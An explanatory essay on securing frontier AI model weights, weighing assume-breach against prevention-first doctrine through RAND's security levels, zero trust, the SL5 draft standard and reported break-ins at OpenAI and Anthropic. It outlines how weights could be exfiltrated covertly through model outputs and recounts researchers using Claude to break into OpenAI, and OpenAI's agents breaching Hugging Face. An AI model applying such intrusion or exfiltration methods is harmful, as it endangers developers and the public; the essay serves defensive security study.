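# Assume-breach and prevention-first security at frontier AI developers

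## What is being protected, and what the two doctrines disagree about

A frontier AI developer trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Training produces the model weights, a very large set of numbers stored in computer files. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. Security specialists broadly agree that the files need strong protection, but they differ over where to focus. The assume-breach school plans for attackers who are already inside the developer's systems and concentrates on confining and catching them. The prevention-first school puts money and effort first into keeping attackers out, because nobody can recall a file once a thief has copied it.

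### The weights, and what a thief gets

A model's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs are good. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described them as massive matrices that developers tend to keep in data centres, and said that some copies were still on researchers' laptops. A frontier model's weight files take up terabytes.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, gave the field its scale of security levels and explained why a model's weights matter so much. They are the product of everything expensive in its development: the computing power, the training data and the improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture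 and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief might be able to work it out from them.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares weights with research ideas. A stolen training method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file works at once. The file also works without the developer's restrictions. Thiergart pointed out that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training the developer added before release.

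Stealing weights means copying them, so the original stays in place and the model keeps answering customers as before. Sending a terabyte at one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours. Any traces will be in access logs and network traffic, and a competent intruder will try to keep both looking normal. According to RAND, most "advanced persistent threats", skilled intruders who stay in a network long term, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew about had never become public.

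The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Because owners may well not notice a theft, the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, though it is no evidence that one has.

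### How a theft would run

RAND lists 38 ways of attacking weights and treats them as parts of a longer sequence, the "cyber kill chain". In a simple version of that sequence, an attacker gains entry, moves laterally, accesses the weights, exfiltrates them and then uses them.

Attackers can get in through software that the developer has failed to update, a zero-day (a flaw unknown to those who could fix it), a supplier or a bribed employee. They may start far from the weights. RAND gives the example of the breach at the password company LastPass, which began with media software on an employee's personal computer; a patch for the flaw had existed for more than two years. Hardening first helps at this entry stage, by removing weaknesses before anyone attacks. It includes patching, isolation, access control and safer code. Insiders with legitimate access do not need to break in, and RAND's experts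 generally agreed that they are a significant source of risk.

In lateral movement, the intruder moves from the first compromised machine to others, collecting passwords and privileges. Hardening still matters at this stage, as internal barriers, and detection is more likely to work because an intruder exploring a network has to do things that ordinary staff seldom do. RAND's recommendations include automated alerts for unusual activity and honeypots, which are decoy systems that legitimate users have no reason to touch.

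Next the intruder has to read the weights in a usable form. Encryption protects a stored file, but a chip ordinarily needs the weights unencrypted to compute with them. Confidential computing is meant to close that gap by shielding data inside protected hardware while the chip works on it. RAND also recommends that authorised staff reach the weights only through narrow software interfaces that make illegitimate copying harder. An intruder can bypass all these protections by finding a less secure copy that the developer has forgotten.

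Exfiltration is the step that moves the data out of the victim's systems. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) studies a remote intruder who has already taken over the server and holds unencrypted weights. The intruder has to send the weights out over the network, hidden inside the model's ordinary answers and slowly enough to escape notice. Assuming that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, the theft fails if the defender detects it before the copy is complete. An egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected environment in a given time, acts at this stage. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the defender benefits because weights are large and a language model's output is mostly predictable, while the attacker benefits from the enormous volume of legitimate traffic.

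The attacker then uses the weights on hardware that the developer does not control, where none of the developer's own technical barriers apply. The developer is left with recovery planning, which means deciding in advance what to do if the weights are stolen. Incident response, the work of confirming, containing and removing a suspected intrusion, applies both before and after the copy is complete. It can prevent the theft if it happens early enough, and otherwise it can close the security gap and establish what was taken.

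### A common vocabulary

*The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0* (NIST, 2024), a general framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts security outcomes into six functions. Govern covers strategy, policy and responsibilities. Identify covers understanding one's assets and the risks to them, and Protect covers using safeguards. Detect covers finding and analysing possible attacks, Respond covers acting on detected incidents, and Recover covers restoring affected assets and operations. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reports that NIST has since built its incident response guidance around the same six functions.

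The table lists the protections by the stages at which they act. Govern and Identify apply at every stage, because a developer cannot protect copies it has lost track of.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Protections that act there | NIST functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Gains a first foothold | Hardening, detection | Protect, Detect |
| Lateral movement | Spreads to other machines | Internal barriers, detection, incident response | Protect, Detect, Respond |
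| Access to the weights | Reads them in usable form | Hardening of the systems that hold them, detection, incident response | Protect, Detect, Respond |
| Exfiltration | Sends a copy out | Egress limits, detection, incident response | Protect, Detect, Respond |
| Use | Runs or alters the model elsewhere | Incident response, recovery planning | Respond, Recover |

The fit is imperfect in two places that matter for the dispute. One is egress limits, which belong most naturally under Protect, alongside other safeguards for data and networks. But they matter against an outside attacker only once that attacker is inside, so they can be counted as part of either doctrine.

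Recover is harder to apply to stolen weights. In a plain-language companion guide, NIST (2024) describes it in terms of restoring systems to operation and checking that backups are sound before relying on them. That suits a company whose files an attacker has destroyed or locked. A developer whose weights someone has copied still has the weights but has lost exclusive possession of them, which no backup can restore. Much of what such a developer would want to plan, such as whom to notify and how to estimate the size of the loss, comes under Respond in NIST's scheme.

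### RAND's five security levels

The protection a developer needs depends on who is attacking. RAND therefore defines five classes of attack operation by the people, time and money they involve, and a corresponding security level for each (SL1 to SL5). Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough upper size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
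| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but significant access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state resources such as intercepted communications |
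| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

SL5 is defined by a weaker claim than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" all or most of the attackers its level is meant to stop, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps essentially the same definition. It is a preliminary draft meant to put SL5 within developers' reach by 2028 or 2029.

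RAND's security levels combine prevention with preparation for a breach. Even SL1 includes basic incident response capabilities. The main theme of SL3 is prevention, through an aggressive reduction of the "attack surface", the total of places where an attacker could try to get in. But in the same list, RAND writes that at this level "one must assume that attackers have unexpected access or capabilities". It therefore calls for redundancy, with two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

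The scale does lean toward prevention, though. It grades a system by the attackers it can thwart, and RAND leaves planning for harm after a theft outside the report's scope, so even an excellent plan of that kind would not raise a developer's rating.

### Two doctrines and three questions

Assume breach is the doctrine of designing and running a system as if an attacker were already inside it. It directs investment towards containing, detecting and responding to intrusions. It is usually paired with zero trust, an architecture that checks every request and trusts no user, device or service because of its location on the network.

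Prevention-first is the view that money and effort should go to keeping attackers out ahead of detection, response and recovery. For model weights, the argument for it is that detecting a theft afterwards does not undo it.

Put this way, the two doctrines are less opposed than their names suggest, partly because "prevention" can mean preventing entry or preventing exfiltration. The draft SL5 standard includes a physical limit on the bandwidth leaving the enclaves that hold the weights, meant to stop exfiltration even if other measures fail. This design both assumes a breach and aims at prevention. Much of the argument between the two schools also conflates three questions that have separate answers.

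Whether a developer can keep attackers out depends heavily on the attacker. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require. RAND held that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, but its interviewees' views varied widely. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

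Whether attackers will get in does not settle which protection a developer should build first, though people tend to assume it does. Someone convinced that a foreign intelligence service will get in may still want to harden first, because hardening keeps out less capable attackers and leaves fewer intrusions to investigate. A developer that trusts its defenses may still begin with a response plan because it costs little.

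*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank work across AI security. Frameworks and playbooks for incident response came third for cost-effectiveness but did not make the top ten for importance. Confidential computing came fourth for importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came eighth. The order of building may therefore depend on whether a developer ranks by importance or cost-effectiveness. Lead time also matters. Thiergart and colleagues begin with facilities and hardware because nobody can add them at short notice. NIST, writing for organisations of every kind, says the order of its functions does not imply priority and advises addressing them concurrently, which is sensible if there are enough people and money.

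The third question is whether building one protection crowds out others by using up budget, engineers' time and management's attention. The answer may differ from one measure to the next. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on the value of modern, well-implemented infrastructure, in part because it lets security teams monitor their systems and respond to incidents. Spending on it therefore serves both doctrines to some extent, while spending on a specialised facility or a custom chip may not. If crowding out is slight, much of the dispute over what comes first becomes less urgent, because a developer could do both. Later sections take up all three questions, beginning with the case that attackers will get in.

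## The case for assuming that attackers will get in

Corporate networks used to rely on a firewall to inspect traffic from the internet, while the machines behind it mostly accepted each other's requests. The assume-breach approach grew out of about two decades of dissatisfaction with that design, and most of its history has nothing to do with AI.

### From the Jericho Forum to current guidance

In 2004 a group of corporate security chiefs founded the Jericho Forum to argue that the network perimeter was disappearing, since staff worked from anywhere and business partners connected directly to internal systems. Later that decade the forum published design principles, the *Commandments*, which required every device to be able to maintain its security policy on an untrusted network. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, popularised the name zero trust in *No More Chewy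 Centers* (2010). The title compares the usual corporate network to a sweet with a hard shell and a soft middle. Kindervag wanted companies to secure access to every resource wherever the user was, give each user the least access the job required, and inspect and log all traffic, including internal traffic.

Google adopted a similar design after a theft. In January 2010 it disclosed that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property, in a campaign that became known as Operation Aurora. Its engineers then rebuilt how staff access internal systems. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes the new design, in which access depends on the device and the user's credentials, regardless of whether the request comes from the office network or elsewhere.

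NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) turned these ideas into a reference design that assumes an attacker is already in the environment. The US National Security Agency's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) listed "assume breach" as a guiding principle, alongside "never trust, always verify" and "verify explicitly". Defenders who assume breach deny requests by default, and they log and inspect all configuration changes, access and traffic. The NSA also wanted them to be ready to assess damage and recover quickly, because every approval of access carries some risk.

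That is still the official position. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) repeats the principles almost unchanged and credits them to NIST. NSA's tone towards perimeter defences has softened a little. In 2021 it judged them unable to meet current needs, and in 2026 it described zero trust as augmenting them. A 2021 executive order requires US government agencies, but not private AI developers, to adopt a zero trust architecture. NSA's guidelines are optional, and each organisation can tailor them.

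### Checking one request for model weights

NIST's document sets out seven tenets. In plain words:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource that needs protection.
2. The organisation secures all communication, whichever network it crosses.
3. It grants access to one resource at a time, for one session.
4. It decides on access by a changing policy that considers the user, the software, the device and, where useful, behaviour and surroundings.
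5. It monitors the condition of every device that it owns or allows to connect.
6. It authenticates and authorises strictly before each access.
7. It collects as much information as it can about devices, network and traffic, and uses it to improve security.

Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer wants to load a new model's weights for an evaluation. Her request goes to a checkpoint in front of the weight store, where both she and her laptop must prove their identity. A decision engine then combines the user, device and context (such as location, time of day and past behaviour) into what NSA calls a tuple, and compares it with the policy for those weights. The policy might let her team load them onto an evaluation cluster but let nobody download them. If the request fits the policy, the engine opens access for that session and logs both the request and the decision. It can repeat the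 check while she works. The weights go directly to the cluster, so they are never on her laptop.

A thief who has an employee's password but uses his own machine fails the device check, and the system logs the attempt. On a traditional network, the password alone would often have been enough to get in.

An attacker who has taken over the engineer's laptop is harder to stop, because he can pass as both the user and the device. NSA accepts that some compromise happens in this case. It claims that the attacker can do only what the engineer's role permits, that internal divisions limit how far he can explore, and that monitoring is more likely to detect him. In the example, he could load weights onto the cluster but not export them. But if the engineer were one of the few people with permission to export weights, the theft would pass the check. The developer would then depend on a second person's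 approval, an egress limit or an alert.

The decision engine is a weak point, since whoever controls it can approve anything. NIST's document lists subversion of the decision process among the threats to a zero trust design. NSA expects a mature system to limit damage and detect intrusions much sooner, but it supports this with worked scenarios rather than measurements.

### The argument and its arithmetic

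Stated as premises, the case for assume breach at a frontier developer runs as follows.

1. A state attacker can try many routes into the developer's systems, and can keep trying.
2. The developer cannot close every route.
3. At some point, therefore, an attacker will probably be inside.
4. The loss then depends on what the intruder can reach, how soon someone notices and what the developer does about it.
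5. The developer should therefore design and fund its security for the period after entry.

The claim about routes has good support, beginning with RAND's list of 38 attacks. NSA wrote in 2021 that attackers, from criminals to states, regularly get past network perimeters. It gave no figures, but it is well placed to know because it both defends networks and breaks into other people's.

AI is also making each attempt quicker and easier. According to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a working attack on it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours now. After OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, OpenAI's president, Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that AI makes old security gaps easier to find and exploit. He added that it also gives defenders new ways to find and fix them,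 so the net effect on the number of routes open to attackers is uncertain. The more directly relevant evidence is the estimate in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that frontier developers' present defences are roughly at RAND's SL3, which is not meant to stop states.

A calculation makes it easier to judge whether expecting attackers to get in justifies spending on what happens afterward. If an attacker makes n independent attempts to enter and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a hundred attempts and p at 2%, that chance is 87%. If hardening halves p to 1%, the chance of entry falls only to 63%.

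Now suppose that an intruder, once inside, has a probability q of 20% of getting away with a complete copy of the weights. The overall risk of theft is then about 17%. Halving p lowers it to 13%, while halving q lowers it to 9%. Halving q helps more because the attacker keeps trying, as states do. Against someone who tries only once, the two improvements would reduce the risk equally.

However, this calculation assumes that the intruder gets only one chance inside. If a state that fails can return by another route, each attempt is a new try at the whole theft, with a success rate of p times q, or 0.4%. The chance that at least one of a hundred such attempts succeeds is 33%. Halving either p or q reduces that chance to 18%, so strengthening internal defences no longer has an advantage over keeping attackers out.

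So the argument depends on a failed intrusion setting the attacker back. Detection and response can do this, because a developer that catches an intruder can close the route he used and look for his tools elsewhere. An internal barrier that blocks him without raising an alert sets him back much less. I think the case for assume breach is therefore stronger when barriers are combined with monitoring, and weak for barriers alone.

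Real attempts are not independent either. A company that patches late is open to attack by many routes at once, and one improvement in its practices can close several of them. The arithmetic also leaves out prices. If halving q costs ten times as much as halving p, a developer with a fixed budget may still do better by spending it on the perimeter.

### Three known entries at AI developers

In 2023 someone broke into the online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed confidential work. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), which relays reporting by The New York Times, states that the intruder took details about the design of the company's AI technologies from forum posts. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, and there was no report of stolen weights. The company had noticed the breach by April 2023, when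 executives told the staff and the board. It is not publicly known how long the intruder had been reading the forum by then. OpenAI did not announce the breach, and outsiders learned of it from anonymous sources more than a year later.

The second case involved a model rather than documents. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, which is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to selected organisations. An unauthorised group reached it on launch day in April 2026, through access that Anthropic had given a third-party contractor. daily.dev's *Unauthorized users reportedly gain access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* adds that the group, active on the chat platform Discord, used Anthropic's naming habits to work out where the model was. The group could put questions to the model, but that access did not give them its weights, and nobody reported that they were stolen.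 Anthropic investigated and said that no systems were affected.

It is unclear whether Anthropic noticed the access by itself. *Anthropic’s ‘Too Dangerous To Release’ AI Model Was Accessed By Discord Group* reports that the group kept using the model without setting off obvious alarms, but this is weak evidence because outsiders cannot see a company's alarms. If the accounts are right, one member had legitimate access as a contractor's worker, and the group used that position to reach a model it had no clearance to use. Checking authorization separately for each resource is meant to prevent this kind of access.

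The best documented break-in at a frontier AI developer happened in July 2026, when three researchers at the security start-up Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude and then reported what they had done. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) describes two flaws that they used in sequence. The first, in third-party software, gave them control of OpenAI's public support forum. The second, in OpenAI's single sign-on system, which lets people use one login for several services, gave them access to the ChatGPT accounts of people who had logged in to the forum, including employees. One employee's account was connected to an internal code repository. The researchers proposed a harmless change there to prove their access, and deliberately avoided viewing sensitive information.

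Hacktron said all this took less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the report and paid a bounty of $6,500. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes the researchers as writing that they could in theory have gone further and reached employees' emails and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

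The repository was itself valuable. 中新经纬's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, cites people familiar with OpenAI's systems who said the repository held the company's algorithmic secrets but probably not its weights. OpenAI's review found "limited" reading of metadata and code changes, and no theft of weights was reported in this case either.

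OpenAI appears to have learned of the entry from Hacktron. Deutscher (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*, reports that Hacktron alerted the company about three hours after taking over the forum, which left OpenAI little time to detect the entry itself. The commentator Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, relays the researchers' finding that only the e-commerce company Shopify noticed their wider campaign against companies with related flaws, even though their test images were crashing the software that processed them.

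These cases make it hard to believe that a frontier developer can keep outsiders out of everything it runs, and none of the three is known to have needed a state's resources. Trent puts the AI fees for Hacktron's whole campaign at under $3,000. Leaving aside the researchers' time and skill, that is within the $10,000 RAND allows for the second smallest of its five classes of attack operation, the class that an SL2 system should stop.

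These incidents are much weaker evidence about model weights. Internal separation may have kept the intruders away from the most valuable systems, or strong defenses around those systems may have done so. The published facts fit both explanations. It is also possible that nobody tried to steal weights. Hacktron stopped on purpose, and the Discord group seems to have wanted to use an unreleased model rather than copy it. A state operation that did target weights would be the least likely to become public.

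### How much of zero trust is prevention

One objection is that the two doctrines differ partly in name only, because zero trust consists largely of preventive controls moved inside the network. In the example of the engineer, the thief with the stolen password was refused access. Denying access by default, granting the least access, dividing the network and encrypting data are all preventive measures. NSA advises designers to protect the critical assets first and then secure the paths to them, and a prevention-first engineer could accept that advice unchanged.

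The NSA's 2026 primer lists 91 activities that bring an organisation to the target level of zero trust. Twelve fall under "visibility and analytics", which covers logging, alerts and analysis. Monitoring, detection and automated response tools under other headings bring the total to roughly a quarter of the list. Most of the rest govern users, devices, software and data. No activity has recovery in its title, although the primer tells organisations to prepare for it. Counting titles doesn't measure cost or effort, but it gives little support to the idea that adopting zero trust means giving up on prevention.

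I think the objection is right about zero trust and only partly right about assume breach. A developer could install every preventive control on the list and still have nobody watching the alerts at night. Under assume breach, the developer takes each barrier in turn and works out what happens if it has already failed. Doing this for OpenAI's support forum before July 2026 would have exposed the path from a public website to employees' accounts. A prevention-first engineer can do the same exercise and respond by adding another barrier, but someone committed to assume breach would also want people and tools to notice the failure, remove the intruder and deal with the consequences. The remaining dispute is over how much of the budget those people and tools should get.

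### Whether the doctrine excuses weak basics

The other objection is that a company expecting intruders whatever it does may try less hard to keep them out, and may describe an avoidable failure as inevitable.

Hacktron got in through a flaw in an image-processing component. The component's developers had fixed it about a year earlier, Deutscher notes, but the forum software still lacked the fix. Ordinary patching would have closed the route. Trent calls the episode a failure to do the minimum expected of a competent security programme. According to 中新经纬, Brockman said that a serious security audit after the summer's incidents had found some serious problems, which OpenAI then fixed. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the industry, citing a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluator that left models under test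 connected to the internet.

None of this shows that assume breach caused the neglect. OpenAI's forum also fell short of assume-breach standards, because a login from a public website should never have given access to an employee's account. Trent's remedies draw on both approaches: treating every component that handles uploaded files as hostile, applying security fixes promptly, and keeping community logins separate from staff work logins. The official guidance doesn't justify neglect either, since NSA's list of activities includes tools for managing vulnerabilities and patches.

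Adopting the doctrine also poses a more practical danger. The NSA warned in 2021 that moving to zero trust needs careful planning to avoid weakening security along the way. It also warned that administrators can tire of refusing requests by default and always assuming that a breach is under way, and that much or all of the benefit is lost if they let the practice slip. A developer that takes engineers off patching to build new access checks may be easier to break into until the checks work, and it will still need those engineers to maintain them.

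## The case for putting prevention first

The central argument for prevention-first security is that detection protects weights only if it leads to action before the copy is complete. If a developer learns on Monday that someone copied its newest weights on Saturday, it can close the route and dismiss whoever helped, but the thief can still run the model. Thiergart and colleagues build this argument into their draft SL5 standard, which requires its limit on outgoing data to stop a theft "even if attempts go undetected".

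### Why a late alarm is worth so little

Much of the conventional advice about recovery comes from crimes that victims can partly undo. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment for the key. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends regular backups, continuity plans and the ability to rebuild systems. A company with sound backups can restore its files without paying. But many ransomware gangs now also copy the files and threaten to publish them, and backups cannot stop them from doing so.

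Payment fraud is partly reversible. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Even after a transfer is completed, the receiving bank can sometimes freeze the account, but no one can freeze a file that has been copied.

Model weights stay safe only if the defender notices an intruder and cuts off access before the intruder finishes copying them. If the defender can do this within 10 days of entry instead of 30, it stops an intruder who needs 20 days to copy the weights but not one who needs five. With ransomware, a faster response always reduces the loss, because the cost of the outage grows until the company restores its systems.

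Discovering a theft of weights late still has some value, since the developer can warn others and protect its next model. The bigger difficulty for prevention-first is that the irreversibility of theft is a reason to use any measure that works before the copy is complete, including detection. A team that catches an intruder on the third day, before the weights have been copied, protects them as well as a preventive control that would have kept the intruder out. Putting prevention first therefore needs further reasons, and its supporters give three: basic hardening costs little for what it stops, it leaves detection teams with less to sort through, and attacks are becoming too fast for people to respond to.

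### What basic hardening stops

The best-known evidence on the first point also comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). In 2009 it studied the intrusions it was seeing and drew up a list of countermeasures. The top four were to let only approved programs run, patch applications, patch operating systems and restrict administrator privileges. According to ASD's *Australian Government Top Four Mitigation*, at least 85% of the intrusions it responded to in 2011 used unsophisticated techniques that the four measures together would have mitigated. *‘Top 4’ strategies to mitigate targeted cyber intrusions* explains that the Australian government made the measures mandatory for its agencies because of that assessment.

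The 85% figure is often quoted loosely. ASD's original statement refers to intrusions, while the explanation for agencies refers to intrusion techniques, and the two differ because some techniques are far more common than others. In both versions, the figure is the agency's judgement of what would have happened, not the result of a trial. It also covers only detected intrusions, which probably leaves out many of the most skilful. A state operation against model weights would most likely fall in the other 15%.

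The four measures need no new research or special hardware, although approving every program in advance is a lot of work where researchers write new code all day. The unpatched forum software behind the July 2026 break-in at OpenAI suggests that the lesson still applies at frontier developers.

ASD has since widened its advice beyond targeted intrusions. It doubled the list to an "Essential Eight", with regular backups among the additions, according to iTnews' *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies*. ASD's current guidance, *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents*, covers foreign intelligence services, ransomware and malicious insiders, among other threats. In it, ASD tells organisations to identify their assets and assess their risks before implementing any of the measures. The detailed version also has chapters on continuous detection and on hunting for intruders. So ASD's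 evidence supports doing basic hardening early, but the agency doesn't offer hardening as a substitute for detection.

### Less noise and less time

Hardening can also improve detection. Suppose a developer suffers 1,000 intrusions a year, ten of them by states, and its analysts can properly investigate 200. If they cannot tell in advance which ones matter, they will investigate two of the ten state intrusions on average. Now suppose hardening stops 85% of the other 990. About 160 intrusions remain, including all ten by states, and the analysts can investigate every one.

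These numbers are invented, and they make the argument look stronger than it is. Automated tools can already handle many crude intrusions, and patching does not reduce the large share of alerts that staff trigger by doing their jobs. Restricting which programs may run helps more than patching here, because an unapproved program then stands out.

The argument from speed is harder to assess. AI has already made attacks much quicker to prepare. If an automated attacker can break in and reach the model weights in an afternoon, a response that waits for a person to read an alert may come too late. But defenders can also automate their responses, and network bandwidth limits how fast an attacker can send data out.

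Faster attacks also weaken prevention that relies on patching. A company that installs patches once a month gives plenty of time to an attacker who can exploit a new flaw within hours. Software makers are responding with more and faster fixes. Anthropic notes that a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. But each patch still has to reach the machines that need it, and some prevention-first engineers have concluded that patching faster is not enough. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from Galois, a company that specialises in mathematical methods for checking software, argues for proving that flaws are absent instead of racing to fix the next one. Others want to keep the weights where attackers can reach few flaws, and the SL5 standard is the most detailed plan for doing so.

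### Inside an SL5 facility

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed, but did not necessarily endorse everything in it. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare and adds them to NIST's catalogue of security controls.

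The SL5 design is mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. Such a developer would get most of a model's value from using it internally, so it could keep the model off the internet. The whole SL5 network is "air-gapped", meaning it has no connection to outside networks. A model that customers use over the internet could not run there, so the design suits unreleased models much better than a company's main product.

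The Weight Enclaves are inside the network and hold the weights and the systems that must work on them directly. Each enclave sits in a single facility and contains as little software as possible.

Under the SL5 standard, a researcher who wants to study the internal workings of a new model works in a "Red Zone", a windowless, shielded space built to US rules for rooms that hold classified information. She enters through interlocking doors and may not bring in any wireless device. Two cleared people must be present at all times. She writes her program on the wider SL5 network because the standard forbids interactive coding inside an enclave. Others test and sign the program, and the enclave's chips will run it only if the signature is valid. The results come back over a link too slow to carry the weights out.

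The chips are meant to protect the weights even from an intruder with full control of the host server, who should see only encrypted data. In this strict form of confidential computing, the weights reach the AI chip encrypted, the chip decrypts them internally, and it encrypts any data again before the server can read it. Each chip can also prove cryptographically what it is and which firmware it runs.

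The rules for personnel also limit access. The developer assigns every post one of five sensitivity levels, with custodians of the weights at the top. Two people, including at least one custodian, must approve operations on the weights. Applicants fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the developer rescreens staff every 13 to 18 months, with the shortest interval for those at the highest level.

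To control its supply chain, a developer has to agree security features with the chip maker while the chip is still being designed, then test a sample of the chips on delivery. Its contracts extend these requirements to subcontractors. Traffic between sites goes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The developer also treats outside training data and code as supplies, and screens them in a separate staging area because an attacker could have planted something harmful in them.

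Most of the standard is designed to keep an intruder from reaching anything useful or carrying it off. For detection, it also requires monitoring of staff with sensitive access and alarms in the Red Zones, with someone responding to an alarm within five or fifteen minutes, depending on how the material is stored.

### What nobody can build yet

Some of this needs only money and time, but other parts need research. Current AI chips fall short of the standard. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected area of the server's main processor rather than on the AI chip itself, and the makers' security claims do not cover physical attacks. Existing chips also do not stop "composition attacks", in which an intruder leaks data by combining operations that are each permitted. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in having the chip check the order of operations,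 or in bundling operations into larger units verified in advance. They do not know whether either approach will work for the tasks developers need, or whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

The best available methods for spotting poisoned training data from outside sources are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker, and the authors say breakthroughs are needed. They also leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, and whether any long-distance link is safe from a state. If none is, developers may have to move large volumes of data between sites on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several data centres.

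In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a state's top-priority operations. Nevo thinks an adequate facility is unlikely to be built without US government support and puts the cost of full-scale construction at tens of billions of dollars. Nevo, who also led the RAND report on model weights, proposes building small pilot sites first, along with research on hardware, personnel screening and formal verification.

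### Proving that flaws are absent

Formal verification means stating mathematically what a program must do and then proving that it does so for every input the statement covers. Testing can only try some of those inputs. Formal verification has existed for decades, but few companies used it because it took years of expert labour. Over the past year, AI has reduced the labour needed.

The largest demonstration is in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds unusual inputs to widely used open-source software to see whether it crashes. They turned existing tests into mathematical statements, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs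 cover 239 test programs across 123 libraries and took a few weeks. Each proof shows that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error. In a memory-safety error, a program reads or writes outside the memory meant for its data, which attackers can often use to take control of the machine.

A small program called a proof checker accepts or rejects every step of Claude's proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude to get them right. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this makes proof-writing an ideal job for language models, since a made-up step fails the check and the model has to try again. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that, before the proofs were finished, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier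 testing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, a library for reading structured text files.

Other groups have obtained similar results on different software. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of the messaging protocol Signal in the unmodified machine code of its main implementation. Anthropic's proofs concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a chip design much less common than x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents the first published proof to cover a complete Linux program on x86.

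Prevention-first security is appealing because a formal proof rules out a whole class of flaws, including zero-days, while a patch removes only one known flaw. Smaller software is also easier to verify. Nevo notes that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code. No one is likely to verify all of it soon, so the stripped-down software of a Weight Enclave is a more realistic target.

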